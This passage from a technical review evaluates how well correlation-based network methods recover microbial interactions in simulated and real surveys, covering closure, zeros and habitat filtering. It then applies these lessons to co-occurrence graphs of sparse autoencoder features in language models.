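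Precision is the share of inferred edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges the method found. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the phi coefficient computed over pairs of taxa instead of tokens. It is 1 for a perfect network and about 0 for edges drawn at random. In sparse networks it is close to the square root of precision times recall.

For example, if 5% of the 1,225 pairs in a community of 50 taxa interact, there are 61 true links. A method that reports 13 links, 10 of them correct, has a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.16 and an MCC of 0.34.

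Some studies report specificity, the share of unlinked pairs that the method leaves unlinked, instead of precision. Specificity can be high even when the inferred network is poor. In this community, a method with 95% specificity would produce 58 false edges, almost as many as there are true links.

### Communities built on Lotka–Volterra equations

Most of these simulations use the generalised Lotka–Volterra model, in which the abundance $N_i$ of species $i$ changes over time as

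$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = N_i\Big(r_i + \sum_j M_{ij}N_j\Big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the growth rate of species $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is the effect of species $j$ on the growth of species $i$. $M_{ii}$ is negative, so every species limits its own growth. $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ are both positive for two mutualists, both negative for two competitors, and opposite in sign for a predator and its prey.

Berry and Widder (2014), in *Deciphering microbial interactions and detecting keystone species with co-occurrence networks*, simulated communities with 100 species per site and an average of two interactions per species. With Spearman correlations of absolute abundances, specificity levelled off at about 25 sites, while recall kept improving up to 100. Converting the abundances to shares added false links, which SparCC removed, but SparCC also missed more true links.

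The false links clustered around hubs (species with many partners). Most joined species two or three steps apart in the true network, as expected of indirect links. Specificity also fell rapidly when more than 20–30% of the species could live in only one of two habitats.

Berry and Widder also compared several measures. Pearson and Spearman found the most true links, mutual information produced the most false ones, and Jaccard had the lowest recall of the measures with high specificity. They conclude that abundance contains important information that presence alone lacks. However, their simulator chose the species at each site largely at random, so presence could reflect an interaction only where one species had driven another out. The result is weak evidence against on/off measures for SAE features, whose firing is not assigned at random.

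In *Correlation detection strategies in microbial data sets vary widely in sensitivity and precision*, Weiss, Van Treuren and colleagues (2016) tested correlation techniques on simulated and real data, including tables with rare microbes and a high proportion of zeros. Some techniques did better than others, but Weiss and colleagues thought all of them needed considerable improvement. According to the review *Network analysis methods for studying microbial communities*, the study compared eight techniques, and they did not handle sparsity, a key problem, well enough.

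The choice of method also depends on how uneven the community is. *Choosing a network analysis method*, an online guide based on the results of Weiss and colleagues, recommends SparCC if the effective number of taxa is below 13. The guide calculates this number as $1/\sum_i x_i^2$. Friedman and Alm's limit of 50 is for an entropy-based version, which gives less weight to dominant taxa.

Weiss and colleagues also simulated different kinds of interaction, but only in communities of up to six species. *Difficulty in inferring microbial community structure based on co-occurrence network approaches* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) extended such tests to communities of up to 100 species and compared nine methods. Five were classical: Pearson, Spearman, their two partial versions and the maximal information coefficient. The other four were designed for data expressed as shares of a total: SparCC, SPIEC-EASI,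 and two penalised relatives of SparCC, REBACCA and CCLasso.

The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all cut-offs. With 50 species and 300 samples, the best methods reached about 0.65 when each species had two partners on average and 0.45 when it had eight. Ranking the pairs at random would give 0.04 and 0.16. The methods designed for shares did no better than the classical ones. SparCC and REBACCA scored below plain Pearson correlation, while CCLasso and SPIEC-EASI scored about the same as it.

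Earlier tests had favoured the specialised methods, but they used the kind of data those methods were built for. They drew abundances from a statistical distribution with a chosen covariance matrix and measured how well a method recovered that matrix. Hirano and Takemoto instead tested whether a method recovered the interactions between species, which is what ecologists usually want to know.

### Why some interactions leave no correlation

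Competition was the easiest interaction for most of the nine methods to detect, and predation was the hardest. Hirano and Takemoto suggest that predator and prey abundances tend to oscillate and so depend on each other in complicated ways. There is a simpler explanation, and theirs is doubtful for their own data because they recorded abundances at a steady state.

At a steady state with all species present, $r + MN = 0$, so the abundances are a linear function of the growth rates, $N = -M^{-1}r$. Suppose that the growth rates vary independently from sample to sample with variance $\sigma^2$, as the description of the simulation implies. The precision matrix of the absolute abundances is then $M^{T}M/\sigma^2$. With $M_{ii} = -1$, the partial correlation between species $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

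$$M_{ij} + M_{ji} - \sum_{k\neq i,j} M_{ki}M_{kj}.$$

The effects of two species on each other add up in their correlation. If two competitors each have an effect of −0.4 on the other and interact with no other species, their correlation is −0.69. If a prey species has an effect of +0.4 on its predator, and the predator has an effect of −0.4 on the prey, the effects cancel and the correlation is exactly zero, so more samples would not reveal the link.

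The sum in the formula creates the opposite error. If two species both affect a third but not each other, their partial correlation is not zero. This is Berkson's paradox again, so even a perfect estimate of direct dependence would contain false interactions. That may help explain why partial correlations did no better than ordinary ones in this test, but closure also worsened their performance. Hirano and Takemoto found that classical partial correlations performed well on absolute abundances and lost much of that advantage on shares.

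What can be detected therefore depends on what varies between samples. Pinto, Benincà and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Species abundance correlations carry limited information about microbial network interactions*. They simulated 10 species in 300 hosts, using a version of the model where growth rates affect only how fast a species reaches its final abundance. In their standard setting, the hosts differed in how strongly the species interacted. They calculated partial correlations from the absolute abundances with added measurement noise.

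When only growth rates varied, the correlations were as uninformative as pure noise. When interaction strengths or carrying capacities (the abundance each species would reach alone) varied, the correlations revealed some links, unless the measurement noise was at least as large as that variation. In all settings, the method was more likely to miss a true link than to add a false one.

One-sided interactions were harder to detect than mutualism or competition. With only two species, where A benefits from B but doesn't affect it, B always grows to its own carrying capacity. If that capacity is the same in every host, B does not vary and can't correlate with anything. The sign of a correlation could also mislead, because exploitation usually gave a positive correlation but sometimes a negative one, and in rare cases evenly matched competitors had a positive one.

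Pinto and colleagues scored exploitative pairs leniently, counting either sign as correct. When they required the correlation to match the effects in both directions, the scores dropped sharply. The drop is unavoidable for one-sided interactions, because a correlation is the same in both directions.

### Eighteen methods in 189 scenarios

In the benchmark by Mariotto and colleagues, species affect each other through food instead of directly. Each species consumes certain resources and releases others as waste. One species helps another if its waste becomes the other's food, and two species compete if they consume the same resource. After the community settles, the simulator changes the resource supply differently for each sample and lets the community settle again. It then draws a limited number of reads, so the data have fixed totals and miss some taxa, as in real sequencing.

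Mariotto and colleagues varied the number of samples and taxa, the density of the network (the share of pairs that interact), the share of interactions that are competitive, the number of reads and the differences between samples. They also used three network shapes: random, scale-free (with a few large hubs) and small-world (where most species have a similar number of links, mostly local). They simulated each of the 189 resulting scenarios 50 times, which gave 9,450 tables for testing 18 methods.

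Recall averaged 0.17 across all methods in the nine scenarios with standard settings (50 taxa, 100 samples and 5% density). SPRING and CCLasso had the highest, at 0.35. Mean precision was near 0.8, so most of the edges the methods drew were correct, especially those from methods based on conditional association. Small-world networks were the easiest to recover. SPIEC-EASI and SPRING reached a median MCC of over 0.7 on them, while no method exceeded 0.4 on the other network shapes.

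The following table shows how the scores changed as Mariotto and colleagues varied one setting at a time, for scale-free networks with medium differences between samples.

| Setting | Range | Median MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, for 50 taxa | 50 to 1,000 | rose from at most 0.3 to about 0.6 for the best methods |
| Taxa, for 100 samples | 50 to 200 | fell to 0 for every method |
| Network density | 2% to 15% | fell from 0.25–0.5 to about 0 |
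| Share of competitive interactions | 0 to 20% | fell from 0.52 to 0.13 for CCLasso, the largest drop |
| Reads per sample | 100% to 1% of the original number | fell from 0.18 to 0.05 across methods |

At 200 taxa, the best methods still had a precision of about 0.35, seven times that of random edges at 5% density, but the methods found so few links that the MCC was zero. On denser networks, the number of inferred edges stayed about the same or fell, so the methods missed a larger share of the true links.

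Plain partial correlation did poorly with few samples but was the best of all 18 methods with more than 500 samples. The lasso penalty helps when samples are scarce, but it also removes true links, and with more than ten samples per taxon its benefit may no longer outweigh that loss. Most methods improved little beyond about 300 samples.

SPRING had the best overall ranking, followed by CCLasso. SparCC had an MCC of about zero and ranked last on individual edges, but it ranked first on the overall shape of the graph, which includes its density and the average distance between taxa. A graph can have about the right number of links and the right distances even when nearly all its links are in the wrong places. Many of the more precise methods also left some taxa with no links, which greatly worsens their scores on such measures. The shape ranking is therefore of little use for finding out which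 taxa are associated.

Mariotto and colleagues ran every method with its default settings and switched off any built-in filter for rare taxa, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. They also left failed runs out of the scores. The mutual-information mode of FlashWeave failed in all 50 runs under standard settings unless the differences between samples were high, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well that mode would work on sparse features.

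### Where the studies disagree

The studies differ in what makes one sample unlike another, and in what the methods receive:

| Study | What differs between samples | Data for the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Berry and Widder | mainly which species are present | absolute abundances or shares |
| Hirano and Takemoto | growth rates and starting abundances | shares, without simulated reads |
| Pinto and colleagues | mainly the strength of interactions | absolute abundances with noise |
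| Mariotto and colleagues | the supply of resources | simulated reads |

The studies disagree most clearly about competition. Hirano and Takemoto found it the easiest interaction to detect, while Mariotto and colleagues found that adding it made networks harder to recover. Mariotto and colleagues suggest that a helpful and a harmful partner can cancel each other's effect on a species. But Hirano and Takemoto found it relatively easy to recover the networks of communities that mix mutualism and competition, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

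The way species compete probably matters more. In the Lotka–Volterra model, competitors slow each other's growth directly. In the food-based simulator, they eat the same resource, and its supply varies between samples. A sample with plenty of it can support more of both species, which raises their correlation and counteracts the negative effect of competition. If this is right, the shared resource hides the competitive link through the same effect that creates false links between species sharing a habitat.

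The studies disagree about the effect of the number of taxa mostly because they held different things constant. Hirano and Takemoto kept the average number of partners per species fixed, and above 20 species the size of the community hardly mattered for most methods. Mariotto and colleagues kept the network density at 5%, so the average number of partners per taxon rose from about 2.5 in a community of 50 to about 10 in a community of 200.

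The extra partners could account for most of the collapse at 200 taxa. Under the $d^3\log p$ rule for penalised regressions, increasing the number of partners from 2.5 to 10 would raise the required number of samples about 67-fold if all taxa had the average number, and the extra taxa would add only another 35%. The density experiment supports this explanation, because the MCC also fell to zero with only 50 taxa when the density was 15% and each taxon had about seven partners.

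The same caution applies to a smaller test by Pinto and colleagues, in which increasing the number of species from 10 to 30 lowered precision. They reduced the network density from a quarter to a sixth, but the average number of species acting on each species still rose from 2.3 to 4.8.

Differences between samples had opposite effects in different studies. Berry and Widder found that separate habitats produced false links, whereas Mariotto and colleagues inferred better networks when their samples differed more. In the latter's simulator, the most varied samples were often those where the external supply of some resources had stopped. The species then depended more on each other's waste, which strengthened the interactions the methods were meant to detect. Variation between samples therefore helps when it acts through the interactions, but does harm when it affects the two species separately.

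It is less clear how much specialised methods help. In Mariotto and colleagues' tests, Pearson and Spearman were only slightly worse than many specialised methods as the number of samples grew. However, they calculated both after a centred log-ratio transform of the non-zero counts, which corrects for closure, so the result is not evidence that Pearson is safe on untransformed shares.

Hirano and Takemoto applied Pearson correlation directly to shares, but their communities were unusually even. They drew growth rates, which also set the carrying capacities, uniformly between 0 and 1. Before interactions are added, 50 such species have an effective number of about 41, so no single species dominates and closure has little effect. Their result doesn't extend to real communities where a few taxa make up most of the sample.

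Some findings are more convincing because they hold across these different simulators. Dense networks are hard to recover, small-world networks are easier than scale-free ones, and SparCC is less accurate than CCLasso or SPIEC-EASI at finding individual interactions. Mariotto and colleagues consider their scores optimistic because some of their simulated tables have fewer rare, very sparse taxa than real ones. Pinto and colleagues discarded every simulation in which a species died out, so their tables had no absent species.

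A method can also score low because it correctly measured an association that did not match an interaction. The simulations compare associations with causal effects, and the predator–prey example shows that the two can differ even with unlimited data. SAE features on the same token do not influence each other, so a recall of 0.17 for interactions between microbes does not estimate how many associations a feature graph would miss.

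### From hundreds of samples to millions of tokens

Mariotto and colleagues found that the ratio of samples to taxa predicted success better than either number alone. Plain partial correlation became the best method above ten samples per taxon. At that ratio, a dictionary of 131,000 features requires about 1.3 million independent tokens. If a million tokens are worth only 15,000 independent ones, as in the earlier example of two features that fire in long bursts, this requires about 87 million tokens in total.

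The ratio still makes the task look easier than it is, because most rows contain no information about a given pair of rare features. Two unrelated taxa that each occur in half of 500 samples will occur together in about 125. For two unrelated features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, it takes 125 million independent tokens to expect as many joint firings. For rare features, the number of joint firings expected by chance is a better guide to the task's difficulty than the number of tokens per feature.

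Computing requirements also grow. With 50 taxa and 500 samples, FlashWeave took about a second and HARMONIES about 46 minutes. SPIEC-EASI with the graphical lasso needed 18 gigabytes more memory for 200 taxa than for 50. For 131,000 features, one full correlation matrix takes about 137 gigabytes at standard precision, before any method starts to invert it.

With enough data, recall should be much less of a problem than it was for microbes, but false links may become more common. When Pinto and colleagues increased the number of hosts from 300 to 3,000, recall improved substantially but precision fell slightly in random networks, even though they corrected for multiple testing. One likely reason is that species that don't interact directly can still have a small, real partial correlation, and 3,000 hosts are enough to detect it. With millions of tokens, a significance test will detect far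 weaker associations of this kind, so an analyst also needs to set a minimum edge strength that takes the features' firing rates into account.

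## Microbiome surveys: how naive networks failed on real data

The true associations in a real survey are unknown, but a researcher can remove every association from the data and see whether a network still appears. Friedman and Alm did this with the Human Microbiome Project, a survey of the microbes at 18 sites on the human body. For each site, they built a Pearson network from the shares, with a cut-off of 0.3. They then made a shuffled copy of the table by replacing each count with a random draw from the same taxon's counts across all samples. This preserved how common and how variable each taxon was but removed any relation between taxa, so every link in the shuffled network had to be false.

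### One dominant taxon in the human microbiome

In samples from the vagina, the inner cheek and the crease behind the ear, the network built from the real data had one taxon with negative links to many others. Shuffled data gave similar patterns, especially at sites where a few taxa make up most of the community, so these links don't by themselves show that the taxon suppresses the others.

In the vaginal samples, the hub was a dominant type of *Lactobacillus*, so closure alone would produce this pattern. SparCC gave no correlation beyond 0.3 in the shuffled data. This suggests that SparCC avoids spurious links from closure, although a method that never drew any links would also pass this test.

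Friedman and Alm then simulated communities of 50 taxa with known correlations. They made one taxon more abundant to lower the effective number of taxa, and kept the rest equally common. Pearson correlation recovered the true links in diverse communities. At diversities typical of the human samples, it produced false links to and among the minor taxa and missed some true links, both positive and negative. SparCC's average error did not depend on diversity, and its worst result was about as good as Pearson's best, though the balance of positive and negative correlations in the simulations favoured SparCC.

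Removing the links that also appear in a shuffled network is a risky way to correct a Pearson network, because shuffling breaks up the groups of taxa that strengthen the closure effect. The shuffled network for the inner cheek had few links, which made the real one look trustworthy, but closure could still have produced some of the real network's links.

For example, suppose ten taxa are equally common and vary to the same modest extent. Five of them always rise and fall together, while the other five are independent of them and of each other. In the shares, each member of the group has a correlation of about −0.52 with each of the five independent taxa. At a cut-off of 0.3, the network has 10 true links within the group and 25 false ones. In the shuffled table, no correlation is stronger than about −0.16, so the shuffled network has no links, and all 35 links in the real one appear genuine.

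Friedman and Alm estimated how many links in the real networks were false by using SparCC's own network as the reference. By this standard, Pearson correlation produced three spurious links for every true one and missed 60% of the true links. Most of the errors came from the body sites with the lowest diversity.

Because the reference was another estimate, these figures measure only how much the two methods disagree. By these figures, if SparCC draws 100 links, Pearson draws about 160, and the two share 40. With Pearson as the reference, SparCC would miss 75% of the true links, and 60% of its links would be spurious. SparCC also had poor edge scores in later simulations. Those scores concern interactions, so they don't show that its correlations were wrong. But Friedman and Alm described their links as interactions, and for interactions the estimate of three spurious links for every true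 one has little support. The result from the shuffled data is much stronger because it doesn't depend on SparCC.

In 2026, *TestNet* reported that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave far too many false discoveries on both shares and raw read counts. Raw counts are not forced to sum to a fixed total as shares are, but every taxon's count grows with the number of reads in the sample, which creates spurious positive correlations. After a centred log-ratio transform, both measures did about as well as a specialised method, but only when rare taxa were strictly filtered. When many rare taxa remained, spurious links returned.

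### Six treatments of the zeros in ocean samples

Wang and Tu first wanted to study the effect of zeros in simulated communities, but their Lotka–Volterra simulations produced fewer zeros than real surveys contain. They therefore used the TARA Oceans table, where the true network is unknown. Some of the six ways of handling zeros they compared resemble the defaults of popular programs. SPIEC-EASI uses a pseudocount of 1, a pipeline called MENA fills in 0.01 when only one of the two taxa is absent, and CoNet leaves out samples with zeros. Two analysts who pick different programs may therefore treat zeros differently without deciding to.

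The choice of treatment for missing values changed the correlations about as much as the choice between Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. Estimating the missing values from similar samples changed the correlations the most. The correlations also differed more between treatments for taxa that occurred in 30 to 60 of the 139 samples than for more common ones.

Negative links were less reliable than positive ones. Most of the strong positive links joined taxa that shared more than 60 samples, but many of the strong negative links joined taxa that seldom occurred together. Berkson's paradox could explain some of these negative links in the networks that excluded samples where both taxa were absent. The most connected taxa also differed between networks, which matters because ecologists often treat such taxa as the most important in a community.

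SparCC's correlations agreed closely with those from the three ordinary measures on the untreated ocean table ($R^2$ above 0.95), though they had disagreed with Pearson's on the human samples. This is probably because the ocean samples are more diverse. If no taxon dominates them as *Lactobacillus* dominates the vagina, closure has little effect and correcting for it changes little.

Even when the true network is unknown, two methods that estimate the same quantity but share only half of their links can't both be right about the rest. Agreement is less informative than disagreement because both methods can make the same mistake. For example, SparCC and Pearson would both link two algae that thrive in bright light but don't interact, and a high $R^2$ between the two methods' estimates would not reveal the error.

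Comparisons between networks can be similarly misleading when the networks are built from different numbers of samples. *Meta-analysis of microbiome association networks reveal patterns of dysbiosis in diseased microbiomes* (Lam and Ye, 2022) used SPIEC-EASI on 4,143 samples of gut microbes from healthy people and people with nine conditions. Proteobacteria, a large group of bacteria, were involved in 34% of the links in the healthy network but in about 59% on average across all ten networks. Lam and Ye suggest that this difference may be a sign of disease. However, the healthy network was built from 2,568 samples and each of the others from 82 to 324. Simulations have shown that the number of samples strongly affects which links a method detects, so the comparison would be more convincing with healthy networks built from equally small subsets.

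### Taxa that share a habitat

Combining samples from different places adds indirect links between microbes, much as a shared topic does between features. For example, two microbes that prefer the same soil will correlate across samples from several soils. Ecologists call this habitat filtering.

Brisson, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *A New Method to Correct for Habitat Filtering in Microbial Correlation Networks*, measured the effect of habitat filtering in two surveys. One covered microbes around the roots of two maize varieties in three soils with different farming histories. The other covered throat samples from the Human Microbiome Project that two sequencing centres had processed. Brisson and colleagues first identified the taxa that were significantly more common in one soil or in one centre's data. They then counted the links between taxa with the same preference, before and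 after a correction that subtracts each taxon's average abundance within a habitat from its abundance in every sample from that habitat.

| Share of links between taxa with the same preference | Pearson | Spearman | Spearman after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize variety Mo17, three soils | 47% | 29% | 18% |
| Maize variety DeKalb2015, three soils | 45% | 23% | 16% |
| Human throat, two sequencing centres | 41% | 39% | 15% |

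In a random network, the share would be 7–8%. In the throat data, the "habitats" were laboratories. About two in five links joined taxa that were more common in data from the same laboratory, which probably reflects how the laboratories handled the samples more than the ecology of the throat.

The corrected networks still have about twice the random share. Some of the excess may be real, since microbes that live in the same soil have more opportunity to interact. The correction is also incomplete for sparse data, because it equalises the averages but not the ranks that Spearman's coefficient uses. Suppose two unrelated taxa are both absent from one of two equally sampled soils, and in the other soil each is below its own average in 80% of samples. After the correction, they still have a rank correlation of about 0.3. Subtracting the average for each text source from rare SAE features would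 leave the same kind of spurious correlation.

Subtracting the soil averages can also remove a real effect. If one microbe feeds another and is more common in one soil, the microbe it feeds may be more common there as a result, and the correction discards this evidence.

Deutschmann and colleagues tried to identify links caused by environmental factors after building the network. Their program, EnDED, examines each pair of linked taxa that share a link to a measured factor, such as temperature, and applies four tests of whether that factor explains the link between them. They used it on a network of 29,820 microbial links from their ten years of bay samples. The individual tests classified between 25% and 85% of the links as environmental, but all four agreed on only 8.3%. Temperature was involved in nearly three quarters of these. Negative links were much more likely than positive ones to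 be classified as environmental, presumably because many connected microbes adapted to different seasons.

In simulations, about 96% of the links that failed all four tests were false. But about 94% of all links in the simulated networks were false, so removing links at random would have been almost as accurate. The program removed 32% of the links, including 25% of the true interactions. A measured factor helps only to the extent that it captures what the taxa respond to, and two factors describe an environment only crudely.

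### Checks against known interactions

A few studies have compared inferred links with interactions that biologists observed directly. *The planktonic protist interactome* (Bjorbækmo, Evenstad and colleagues, 2019) compiled about 2,500 interactions involving planktonic protists from roughly 500 publications over 150 years. Protists are mostly single-celled organisms, such as diatoms and other algae.

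Only 29 of the 29,820 links in the bay network (0.1%) matched an entry in this database, and 17 of those 29 joined the same two groups, a genus of diatoms and an unidentified group of bacteria. The 0.1% does not measure the network's accuracy, because the database contained only 34 of the network's 171 genera. If the links were spread evenly over the genera, only about 4% could have matched anything. *Disentangling temporal associations in marine microbial networks* adds that ecologists know equally little about which microbes do not interact, so an unmatched link is not known to be wrong.

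Gleich, Mesrop and colleagues (2025), in *With a little help from my friends*, found a higher rate in almost 15 years of samples from off Southern California. They used the graphical lasso to build one network for the surface and one for a deeper, algae-rich layer. The database supported 637 of 31,679 links between taxa at the surface and 712 of 32,120 in the deeper layer, about 2% each.

Part of the difference comes from looser matching. More than 80% of the matches paired a parasite with a host, and the classification of the main parasites is so unsettled that Gleich and colleagues accepted matches at the level of a broad group. The database held 65 parasitic relationships whose partners both occurred in the data, but the surface network had 539 parasitic matches, so one documented relationship often counted many times.

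A rate of 2% is also hard to interpret without knowing what percentage of randomly chosen pairs would match. The 1,326 sequence variants form about 880,000 possible pairs. If 2% of those would count as matches under the same rules, the network did no better than chance. The comparison between depths is a little more encouraging. The two networks shared fewer than 9% of their links, but this is still roughly twice the overlap expected between two random graphs of the same size.

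One of the matches shows how a method designed to exclude indirect links can still produce one. The surface network linked *Dinophysis*, a single-celled predator, to the alga *Teleaulax*. *Dinophysis* uses chloroplasts from this alga, but it gets them by eating a third organism, *Mesodinium*, that has eaten the alga. *Mesodinium* was missing from the data, probably because the sequencing method could not detect it, so the graphical lasso could not adjust for it.

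Laboratory tests are more direct but cover far fewer pairs. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (*Droplet microfluidics-based high-throughput bacterial cultivation for validation of taxon pairs*, 2022) grew bacteria from a Beijing wetland in thousands of small wells and built 65 networks from what grew there. They then isolated bacteria that matched four positively linked pairs of taxa and grew 36 combinations of isolates side by side on agar plates. Most showed no visible interaction, and some showed competition.

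They also grew one of the pairs in liquid. Four isolates of *Aeromonas* had identical marker sequences, so they counted as the same taxon. When grown with a *Pseudomonas* isolate, three of them declined sharply after about 12 hours, just as *Pseudomonas* began to grow, while the fourth grew in step with it. The positive link therefore corresponded to apparent competition in three cases and to neutrality or mutual benefit in the other. A single edge can't represent such different relationships, however good the statistics are.

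These experiments do not give a reliable rate of false links, because bacteria may behave differently in rich broth than in a wetland. The way the sequences were grouped may also have created some of the links. The study's list of most frequent pairs has 18 entries, and in 13 of them both taxa belonged to the same genus. Many bacteria carry several slightly different copies of the marker gene, so some of these pairs may be two sequences from the same cells, much like two SAE features that split one concept.

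Co-occurrence can also be misleading for larger animals. Holt's *Reflections on the Challenge of Inferring Ecological Interactions from Spatial Data* discusses a test in which a measure of co-occurrence indicated positive interactions between desert rodents, although experiments had shown negative ones. Competitors that need the same habitat often live in the same places.

### Whether a link is evidence of interaction

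Some ecologists have concluded that these networks reveal very little about interactions. In *Use and abuse of correlation analyses in microbial ecology*, Carr and colleagues (2019) argue that correlation almost never gives reliable information about direct interactions in real ecosystems, even when combined with other types of data. A year later, Blanchet, Cazelles and Gravel made a broader case, covering all species, in *Co-occurrence is not evidence of ecological interaction*. They traced the hope of using co-occurrence to learn how communities form back to 1907. Interactions may well affect which species occur together, but that doesn't mean we can infer the interactions from the occurrences. The review *From diversity to complexity* lists several other processes that shape soil communities, including environmental filtering, limited dispersal and the order in which species arrive.

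Defenders of the networks mostly make the more modest claim that they suggest interactions to test. Berry and Widder call a properly produced network a powerful tool for generating hypotheses for targeted experiments to test. Pinto and colleagues think correlations may hint at interactions but need independent validation, and Lam and Ye describe association analysis as a way to narrow the search. Among the successes, Brisson and colleagues mention a link between a marine flatworm and a green alga that researchers first predicted from correlations and then confirmed under the microscope.

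Carr and colleagues also accept that associations can reduce the number of hypotheses to test, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Both can be right. Suppose that 1% of all pairs in a community interact, and that a method links 80% of these pairs but also 5% of the others because they share habitats. Only about 14% of the links would be interactions, so any single link is weak evidence. But an experimenter would find interactions about 14 times as often by testing linked pairs as by testing random ones.

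Finding out whether real networks achieve anything like this requires experiments on unlinked pairs as well. Jiang and colleagues co-cultured only linked pairs, so we can't tell whether linked pairs interact more often than unlinked ones. The confirmed flatworm link has the same limitation, because we can't tell from one success how many other predictions would have failed.

Better data could raise the success rate. *Inferring microbial interactions from relative abundance*, a post that accompanied the article by Carr and colleagues, recommends also measuring the environment, absolute biomass and the order of events, but says experiments are still necessary. The review *Microbial Interactions in Food Fermentation* also says that predicted interactions need confirmation in culture, but notes that networks can cover communities too complex for culture methods.

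Published networks are often too large for anyone to test in this way. In 2026, *Plant Identity Shapes Core Microbiomes on Green Roofs* used SparCC to build networks of 353 to 509 taxa from eight samples each, and every network had at least about 6,100 links. With eight samples, the ordinary correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed variables falls outside ±0.7 about 5% of the time. Among 353 unrelated taxa, a cut-off of ±0.7 would produce about 3,100 links by chance.

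## Feature graphs drawn from language models

Researchers have drawn graphs of SAE features using most of the measures that ecologists tried on microbes. Few of these studies compare their links with a null model. The window within which two features count as firing together ranges from one token to a whole textbook chapter, and its length can matter more than the choice of measure.

### The choice of text window

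The two medical features from the discussion of partial correlation, which fire independently on 1% of medical tokens and nowhere else, make a simple test case. If every window keeps to one topic, their association is:

| Window | Windows containing A | Phi | Jaccard | NPMI | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| 25 tokens, about a sentence | 2.2% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 3.3 |
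| 256 tokens | 9.2% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 tokens, a short document | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.3 |

The features are the same in every row. Each is active in 92% of 256-token medical blocks and in no other blocks, so over long windows both features only mark the topic. An analyst working with whole documents would take them for duplicates.

PMI stays the same because the features fire together ten times as often as chance predicts at every length. As a rough test, if PMI is higher on single tokens than in documents, the features share more than a topic. For example, if the two medical features shared half their firings, their PMI would be about 9 bits on tokens and still 3.3 bits in documents.

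The choice of window can also reverse the sign of an association. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" rarely fire on the same token, but both can fire in the same timetable. Windows of unequal length inflate overlap in the same way that tokens with many active features do. If a feature's chance of firing in a document is proportional to the document's length, and the standard deviation of the lengths equals their mean, unrelated rare features will share twice as many documents as the hypergeometric model predicts.

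Computing correlations over very few windows causes a different problem. Deng and colleagues correlated features within a single prompt, keeping only the five strongest features per token in each layer and removing features with a firing rate above 1%. In a ten-token prompt, two features that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, even if one represents the country and the other capitalised words. For features that fire on one token, the paper's correlation threshold of 0.9 therefore tests only whether the token is the same. Computing the correlation over many prompts would separate such features.

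A correlation of 0.9 over a long text is more informative, because the two features must fire in the same places and vary together in strength. Pearson's $r$ is therefore a reasonable way to find the same feature in another layer or SAE, if a few huge activations don't dominate it. It is less suitable for finding related but different features.

### Phi and the geometry of features

Li and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of measures on SAE features. They used an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that has about 16,000 features, with an average of 41 active per token. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, keeping at most 1,024 tokens of each, and split these into blocks of 256 tokens. For every pair of features, they counted the blocks in which both fired.

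They calculated five measures from these counts: simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, the overlap coefficient and phi. They used each measure as a similarity score, without drawing edges, and divided the features into groups by spectral clustering, which keeps strongly connected items together. With two groups, clustering by phi separated features for code and mathematics from features for English text. With three, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers and other long texts. The group for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures.

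Li and colleagues then asked whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They clustered the features a second time, using only the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction, and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back. Co-occurrence groups built with phi scored highest on both tests.

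One control shuffled the labels of the geometric groups, and the other replaced the decoder directions with random ones. The real results for phi were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these controls, so co-occurrence and geometry are clearly related. However, with thousands of features, even a modest relation lies many standard deviations from chance, and neither control tests whether phi's lead over the other four measures is reliable.

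Part of phi's lead probably comes from the long window. If firings were random, a feature with the average firing rate in this SAE would appear in 47% of blocks. The true share must be lower, because firings cluster together and Li and colleagues ignored activations of 1 or less. If it were 30%, two independent features would have an expected Jaccard of 0.18 and an expected overlap coefficient of 0.3, but an expected phi of zero. On single tokens, the chance level of Jaccard is also close to zero, so phi would have less of an advantage.

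### Whether geometry can judge a measure

Agreement with geometry is not independent evidence for a measure, because an SAE learns its directions from the same kind of text used to measure co-occurrence. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer features than the model merges parts of correlated features. They attribute this to the reconstruction loss and think the conditions for it almost certainly hold in language models.

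A small example shows how such merging can produce agreement. Suppose the model has three features A, C and M with perpendicular directions $a$, $c$ and $m$, each of length 1, and the SAE has room only for A and C. If M is rare but is active on half of A's firings, the direction that reconstructs the activations best whenever A fires is about $a + 0.5m$. If the same is true of C, its direction becomes $c + 0.5m$. The cosine similarity of the two is then

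$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5^2} = 0.2,$$

although the model's own directions for A and C have nothing in common. A and C will also tend to appear in the same blocks of text, because both accompany M. The link between them is indirect, yet it shows up in both the geometry and the co-occurrence counts. A measure that reported this link would gain from the comparison, and one that removed it would lose.

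Conversely, when an SAE covers temperature with a series of features that each respond to a narrow range, neighbouring features may well have similar directions but seldom fire on the same token. A correct measure of co-activation should be low for these pairs, even though their directions are similar.

Li and colleagues' result therefore supports using phi to group features by broad subject over blocks of text, but gives little evidence about which measure produces the best individual edges. Their clusters also matched the document types in the Pile, which they had not used to form the clusters. This check is more useful for their purpose, though it suggests a shared subject explains much of the co-occurrence.

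### Conditional dependence and shuffled controls

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports sparse and stable graphs that neither cosine similarity nor raw correlation explains well, and takes this as a sign of structure that the other methods miss. But an unreliable graph would also match cosine similarity poorly, so the evidence for that structure has to come from the controls.

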